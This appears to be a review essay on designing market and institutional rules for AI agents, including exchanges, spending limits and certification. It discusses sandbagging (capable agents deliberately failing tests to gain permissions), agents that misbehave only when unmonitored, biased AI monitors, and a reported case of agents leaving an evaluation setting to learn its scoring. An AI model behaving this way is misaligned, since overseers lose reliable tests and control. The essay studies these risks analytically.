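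Agarwal and colleagues also show that agents may not settle at this balance, so they use a program that keeps adjusting both agents' rewards during training. This reduced hallucinations (confident but wrong solutions) by up to 52% in a small language model that wrote code. When they trained the solver without an auditor, it learned to decline almost every problem. Their method combines the two approaches, because the designer sets the rules of a game and the resulting rewards change the models. An exchange can use only the first part of this method, because it cannot retrain its members' programs.

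In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) applies similar reasoning to competing modules inside a single AI system. Chai argues that good institutions can make misalignment disadvantageous, detectable and correctable, but cannot eliminate it, and that correcting behaviour directly is necessary for now.

### The case for better agents and stable rules

Chen and colleagues favour redesigning markets, but they also set out the opposing view, that we should improve and certify agents while keeping institutions stable. Certification, better forecasting and more reliable tool use can prevent many failures without any change to the market. People can also understand, audit and anticipate fixed rules.

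Some failures have little to do with the market's rules. Chen and colleagues cite Project Swap, an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents traded books on behalf of 201 people. The result scored 0.55 by the participants' own rankings of the books, when 0.89 was attainable. About 85% of the shortfall arose because the agents had an imprecise idea of what people wanted, which a different trading rule would not have corrected.

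In reply, Chen and colleagues argue that better agents improve a market only if its rules are suitable. They use George Akerlof's theory of used-car sales, in which careful reasoning by buyers can destroy a market. Suppose half the cars on sale are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, and buyers can't tell them apart. A careful buyer offers no more than the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and only the bad cars remain. More intelligent buyers would reach this point faster. A rule requiring sellers to give a warranty could keep the good cars on sale.

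Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that existing rules should stay wherever certified agents can achieve the objective under them. This default is sensible because market reforms have often imposed costs on honest users. But certification relies on tests, and a capable agent may have a reason to do badly on them.

### Agents that can hide what they can do

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) gives the most detailed theory of this problem. In its model, a designer doesn't know what an AI agent wants, what it can do, or what it can find out. The designer commits in advance to rewards or permissions that depend on what the agent reveals about itself, for example through its test results. The agent then learns more about the situation and acts.

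In the auctions described earlier, participants only reported what they wanted. Here the agent also acts, so the rules must make it best for the agent both to report honestly and to follow the designer's recommendation. Deterring each kind of misbehaviour separately is not enough, because an agent might pretend to be harmless to gain wider permissions and then misuse them.

The designer has one advantage, because agents can't fake the ability to solve a difficult problem. Agents that have the ability can hide it by failing the test on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging".

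What rewards can achieve depends on what the designer can measure:

| What the designer can measure exactly | What rewards can achieve |
|---|---|
| Neither the action nor the circumstances | Nothing |
| The circumstances only | Reward the agent for accurate predictions, but not for acting well |
| The action only | Encourage or discourage an action equally in all circumstances |
| Both | Get the agent to do what the designer wants every time |

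The last row applies only if the designer can make rewards and penalties as large as necessary. An exchange is usually in the row above. It sees every order but does not know what a share is really worth, so it cannot reward traders for moving the price towards that value.

A spending limit illustrates how sandbagging works in the model. Suppose the right amount to spend on a task is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size. The agent knows the right amount but always wants to spend $400 more. The best limit is $600, because the limit takes effect whenever the right amount is above $200, and the average right amount in those cases is $600. By the same reasoning, the best limit for an agent that wants to overspend by $100 is $900.

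Suppose the agent is either weak (able to handle purchases of up to $800) or strong (able to handle purchases of up to $1,000). The designer tests it to find out which.

| How alignment varies | Weak agent | Strong agent | What the strong agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agents are better aligned | Overspends by $400, best limit $600 | Overspends by $100, best limit $900 | Passes the test to get the higher limit |
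| Stronger agents are worse aligned | Overspends by $100, best limit $800 | Overspends by $400, best limit $600 | Fails on purpose to get the higher limit |

If stronger agents are better aligned, the test lets the designer do as well as if they knew each agent's type, because the strong agent wants to pass and the weak one can't. If stronger agents are worse aligned, the test is useless. The designer can then do no better than give both agents the same limit, about $710 if they are equally likely, which is too strict for the weak agent and too generous for the strong one.

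An exchange that let programs hold larger positions if they passed harder tests would also be assuming that more capable programs are better aligned. Bergemann and colleagues find that if alignment first worsens and then improves with capability, the designer should give agents in the middle range the same limit and relax it only for those that prove they are very capable.

The simplified model considers only upper limits on what the agent may do, and the designer sets them once, whereas a real operator could revise the rules after seeing what agents did. It also treats an agent as having consistent preferences. Bergemann and colleagues say these preferences may be whatever training has reinforced, or a convenient description of choices that follow a stable pattern.

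### What a rule needs in order to work

A rule cannot reliably reduce a harm if the operator has no good way to measure it. Törnberg's proposal for scientific journals run by AI agents shows how hard measurement can be. Agents can write papers much faster than anyone can review them, so Törnberg suggests that their owners earn credits by reviewing and spend them to submit papers. But an agent could earn credits with superficial reviews, because judging the quality of reviews is harder than counting them. Törnberg proposes having the reviews reviewed too, which adds to the work the scheme was meant to manage.

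Changing the rules also works only if the rules govern the harmful actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the setting of a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently to learn how the scoring worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A better scoring formula would not have closed off that route. If agents care about their scores, raising the value of a high score may give them more reason to look for such routes. Market operators have the same difficulty with side payments and contracts on other venues. They can try to confine agents to the market by technical means, but they may not find every way out.

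Penalties and rewards work only if the agent values what the operator can take away or provide. Suppose a firm tells its agent to raise a price at any cost, and the exchange fines the firm $1 million. The agent may carry on as before. The fine works only if the firm changes the agent's instructions, retrains it or switches it off, so the rule depends on someone changing the agent. This is one reason Törnberg wants identifiable people or organisations to be responsible, backed by records of what each agent did and which model it used.

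Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that AI agents may not be rational enough to respond to incentives. They reply that developers explicitly train these agents to optimise objectives, so the assumption of rationality may fit them better than it fits people. This training probably makes agents respond to some incentives, but not necessarily to those a market operator controls.

A rule can affect an agent that does not understand it. Bergemann and colleagues point out that repeated selection can have the same effect as strategic reasoning. If firms keep the programs that make money and drop the rest, manipulation should become rarer once it is unprofitable. This takes time, because a program trained under the old rules may continue to manipulate until its owner notices the losses. Selection can also backfire, since removing only the programs that get caught favours those that misbehave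 when unmonitored.

Operators also can't offer unlimited rewards. In another result, Bergemann and colleagues show that a designer with several agents can get them to carry out any plan within their abilities by scoring each agent on how well its report predicts the others' reports. This works if different kinds of agent have different beliefs about one another, but the scores may have to be very large, and some penalties are infinite. Large scores cost no money in training, but an exchange has to pay rewards in money and can't collect more in penalties than a trader has.

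Rules that make an action impossible, such as a ban on late cancellations, avoid this problem and work even on an agent that ignores money.

Honest users must also be able to afford a rule. Suppose each of 200 agents has a 1% chance of being a manipulator, and each manipulator does $10,000 of damage a day, so the expected damage is $20,000 a day. A rule that prevents all of this damage and costs each agent $50 a day, or $10,000 in total, is worthwhile. If certifying the agents lowers that chance to 0.25%, the expected damage falls to $5,000 a day, and the same rule costs more than it saves.

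### When each approach needs the other

In that example, better agents are a substitute for the rule. The same is true of Duffie and Dworczak's benchmark formula, where the administrator can give small trades more weight if few traders are likely to manipulate them.

Substitution is riskier when all the agents share a model. The expected damage without certification is still $20,000 a day, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing $2 million a day. An operator whose market could not survive such a loss might keep the rule even if certification makes the rule look too expensive on average.

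Bergemann and colleagues find that changing the rules and changing the agent can also strengthen each other. They compare reducing an agent's average bias with learning more precisely what its bias is, which they call interpretability. Either improvement can justify loosening a spending limit by the same amount. An agent that is equally likely to overspend by $100 or $400 should have a limit of about $710, the same as one that is certain to overspend by $290.

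Reducing an agent's average bias and reducing uncertainty about its bias are each worth more when combined with the other. Suppose the designer knows only that an agent's bias is either $150 above or $150 below its average. In the model, removing this uncertainty is more than twice as valuable when the average bias is $150 as when it is $250. A better-aligned agent gets a higher limit, so the designer gains more from being sure how it will use that freedom.

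The sandbagging result is another case where whether the rules work depends on the agents. A test can safely be used to decide how much freedom agents get only if the more capable agents are better aligned. The test cannot make that true, so developers would have to achieve it through training.

Rules may also depend on a monitor with aims of its own. Bergemann and colleagues consider a weak AI monitor that understands a stronger agent's bias and sets its rewards. If the monitor can choose any rewards, it replaces the stronger agent's bias with its own. They show that the designer can prevent this by carefully restricting the menu of rewards, but must know the largest bias the monitor could have. The same concern applies to a human operator who profits from a flawed rule.

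Rules can in turn make it easier to align agents. An agent that can place only a few kinds of order has fewer ways to misbehave, so its developer has less to test. Rules can also protect firms that correct their programs voluntarily. A firm that corrects a spoofing program as Byrd did gives up much of its profit, while its rivals may continue to spoof. If the exchange makes spoofing unprofitable for everyone, the firm can correct its program and still compete.
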